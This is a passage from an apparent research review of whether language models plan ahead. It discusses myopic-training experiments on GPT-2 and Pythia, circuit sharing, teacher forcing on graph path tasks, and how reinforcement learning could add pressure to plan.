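The gap is largest for problems of intermediate difficulty. It disappears when both models succeed and nearly disappears when both fail. If the gap grows with model size, part of the reason could therefore be that larger models can solve problems on which pre-caching makes a difference.

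Another test padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Predicting a padding zero takes almost no computation, so a model can use those positions to prepare the answer. With ordinary training, the model did better when numbers were padded to ten digits than to five. With myopic training, the longer padding reduced accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra zeros made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits.

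### GPT-2 on ordinary text

The researchers trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on 4.6 million passages of ordinary text, each up to 64 tokens long. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not attend to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33.

Attention to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that improvement. Its loss was still 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's, so it gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average (a geometric mean). Most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier hidden states seems to come from breadcrumbs.

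The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage and worse later, as one would expect if the ordinary model uses some capacity early on to help with later tokens. To estimate how much this hurts next-token prediction, Wu and colleagues trained another model that took the hidden states for earlier tokens from the trained ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. This model did slightly better than the ordinary one, so GPT-2 appears to give up a little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

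### The gap across Pythia sizes

Wu and colleagues then compared eight Pythia models. Training the larger ones from scratch would have required much more data, so they started from the pretrained models and continued training on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once normally and once myopically.

The gap in loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Wu and colleagues report the losses only in a plot and don't give the gap at each size as a number. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small models but is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

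Their training settings also changed with size. The number of updates in the table is the number of sequences divided by the batch size.

| Pythia model | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 70M, 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,000 |
| 1B, 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,000 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,000 |

Both kinds of training used the same settings at each size, so the settings alone can't create a gap, but they could affect how the gap grows with size. Every model began with whatever pre-caching it had learned in its original training, and myopic training had to replace it. The 2.8B model had eight times as many updates as the 160M model to lose that pre-caching, which could widen its gap. If some pre-caching still survived in the large models, their measured gap is too small. Training several sizes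 from scratch on the same data would avoid both problems.

The short sequences are another limitation, because they exclude any preparation for text more than 63 tokens away. Wu and colleagues also found that, throughout the original training of Pythia-410M, the part of the gradient from each position's own loss was consistently larger than the part from later losses, but they measured this at only one model size.

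### Pre-caching without planning

The Pythia results suggest that larger models gain more from pre-caching, which means computing information for later tokens. Pre-caching need not involve a goal or even a prediction about later text, although Wu and colleagues describe it as planning for the future.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) gives the example of an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. It relies on an earlier layer to record, at each position, which token came before. That record is about the past, but storing it counts as pre-caching if it is useful only to later positions. Rofin and colleagues built a toy task that requires this kind of two-layer mechanism, and models with myopic training could not learn it. A larger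 myopia gap could therefore mean that larger models have more such mechanisms, without planning more for later words.

Planning is also possible without pre-caching. When a model represents "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is", this helps it predict "an", the next token. Myopic training still optimizes that prediction, so a myopic model could in principle learn to plan here. The myopia gap would then not reflect the best evidence of latent planning in Qwen3. It is better suited to cases such as a rhyme stored at a newline, where the benefit comes several tokens later.

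Rofin and colleagues identify a third way for a model to acquire features that don't help with the next token, which they call circuit sharing. The same parameters operate at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can appear at another where it has no use. Myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing, so its effects count as breadcrumbs in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

The researchers tested the three explanations on a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of the board from its hidden states, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. They repeated the model's training with the same data order and measured how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. For the irrelevant squares, the 95% confidence interval was 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing and 0.55 to 3.05 for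 pre-caching. The interval for direct usefulness, −4.69 to 2.74, included zero.

Circuit sharing could help explain why Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme with probes at newlines where patching had almost no effect. A model needs the rhyme near the end of the second line, and the parameters that represent it there also operate at the newline. Training planning probes on ordinary and myopic versions of each Pythia model would test how much pre-caching contributes to rising probe accuracy. If accuracy rose just as steeply in the myopic versions, pre-caching would not be the main cause.

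### Why planning might appear only in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models do it only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their loss. A model must learn both to anticipate a particular word and to prepare for it, and the preparation differs between tasks. For example, a model that learns to choose "an" before "accountant" doesn't thereby learn to write a line of verse that leads to "rabbit".

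The training benefit of planning can be small. Suppose a choice that requires planning comes up once every 1,000 tokens, and planning raises the probability of the correct word from 50% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(0.9 / 0.5) / 1,000, or about 0.0006. Making every correct token 1% more probable would lower it by 0.01, about 17 times as much. A small model would do better to use its capacity for the second improvement, while a larger one may have enough for both.

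If this is right, planning should appear one task at a time, starting with common tasks that affect the loss most. Hanna and Ameisen's base models fit this prediction fairly well. They learned to choose "an" but never became reliable at choosing "is" before a number, which presumably comes up less often in ordinary text. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, but one could follow models of several sizes through training and check whether planning appears only after the gains from simpler patterns have levelled off.

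Experiments that force models to look ahead also suggest that looking ahead uses capacity. *LightMTP* (2026) defines anticipation cost as the decline in next-token prediction divided by the improvement in predicting later tokens. At the model scale it studied, making hidden states more informative about later tokens eventually worsened next-token prediction. The ratio varied about a hundredfold between training methods, so it depends on more than capacity. Larger models may handle this trade-off better, since *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) cites earlier work in which multi-token training helped with tasks such as coding only above roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters.

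### Training on correct prefixes

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the usual training method, called teacher forcing, also weakens the pressure to plan. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else.

Their example uses the same kind of graph as the search experiments by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, with several paths leading out from a central node. Here the model must write out the whole path from the centre to the goal node, not just its first step. The difficulty arises in two stages:

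1. During training, the model sees the correct nodes so far. It can predict each later node by looking up what the previous one connects to, without considering the goal.
2. Only the first step away from the centre requires the model to know where the paths lead. Once it has learned the look-up, that step is the only part of the answer that can still teach it to plan.

Suppose finding the first step takes l operations, each with C candidates, and the answer is right only if every operation is right. Then there are Cˡ combinations to search, or 100,000 for five operations with ten candidates each.

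Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs with d paths they chose the right path only about one time in d, as if choosing at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many paths. Training them to write the path backwards from the goal made the task much easier, because each node has only one predecessor.

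Hiding the correct prefixes during training also helped on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models then failed to fit even their training data. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reliably solved a version of the task with a different objective, predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

These results show that ordinary training can fail to teach planning even when the architecture could learn the task. They aren't enough to conclude that larger models will plan more. One of the transformers that failed in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments was a pretrained GPT-2 Large. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models on the first step alone, much larger models learned to plan only a few more steps ahead than small ones.

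Planning is also usually easier to learn in ordinary text than on these graphs. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", teacher forcing supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make the noun harder to predict. But the mistake still raises the loss on "an", so training somewhat favors anticipating the noun.

### Reinforcement learning and post-training

An Alignment Forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguishes two kinds of looking ahead. Ordinary training can make a model predict one token less accurately in order to predict later ones better, which is called pre-caching. It does not encourage the model to choose a token to make later ones easier to predict, because the model's own choices never become part of the training text.

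On-policy reinforcement learning changes this. The model writes a complete response x, receives a reward R(x), and learns from what it wrote. In the simplest version, training moves the parameters in the direction

average of R(x) · Σ ∇ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

where ∇ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) is the direction that makes token xᵢ more probable. The reward for the whole response multiplies the term for every token, so an early word becomes more likely if it tends to lead to a good ending. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan because they have to deal with the consequences of their own mistakes. They did not test this.

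However, the pressure may not produce latent planning. A model that improvises a good rhyme gets the same reward as one that planned it. A single reward for a long response also does little to identify which early word mattered. And if the model can write out its plan as part of its reasoning before it answers, it may have less need for an internal one.

Even so, the possibility affects comparisons between model sizes if a developer uses reinforcement learning only on its large models and distils the small ones from them. Post-training can matter, since instruction tuning changed recall of both "is" and "an" in the models Hanna and Ameisen studied.

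Comparing base models avoids the problem but leaves out the versions most people use. Researchers could also give models of every size the same reinforcement learning and test for planning before and after. A larger model will usually reach a higher reward after the same number of updates, so researchers would need to decide whether to match the models by updates or by reward. Doing both would show whether the choice affects the result.
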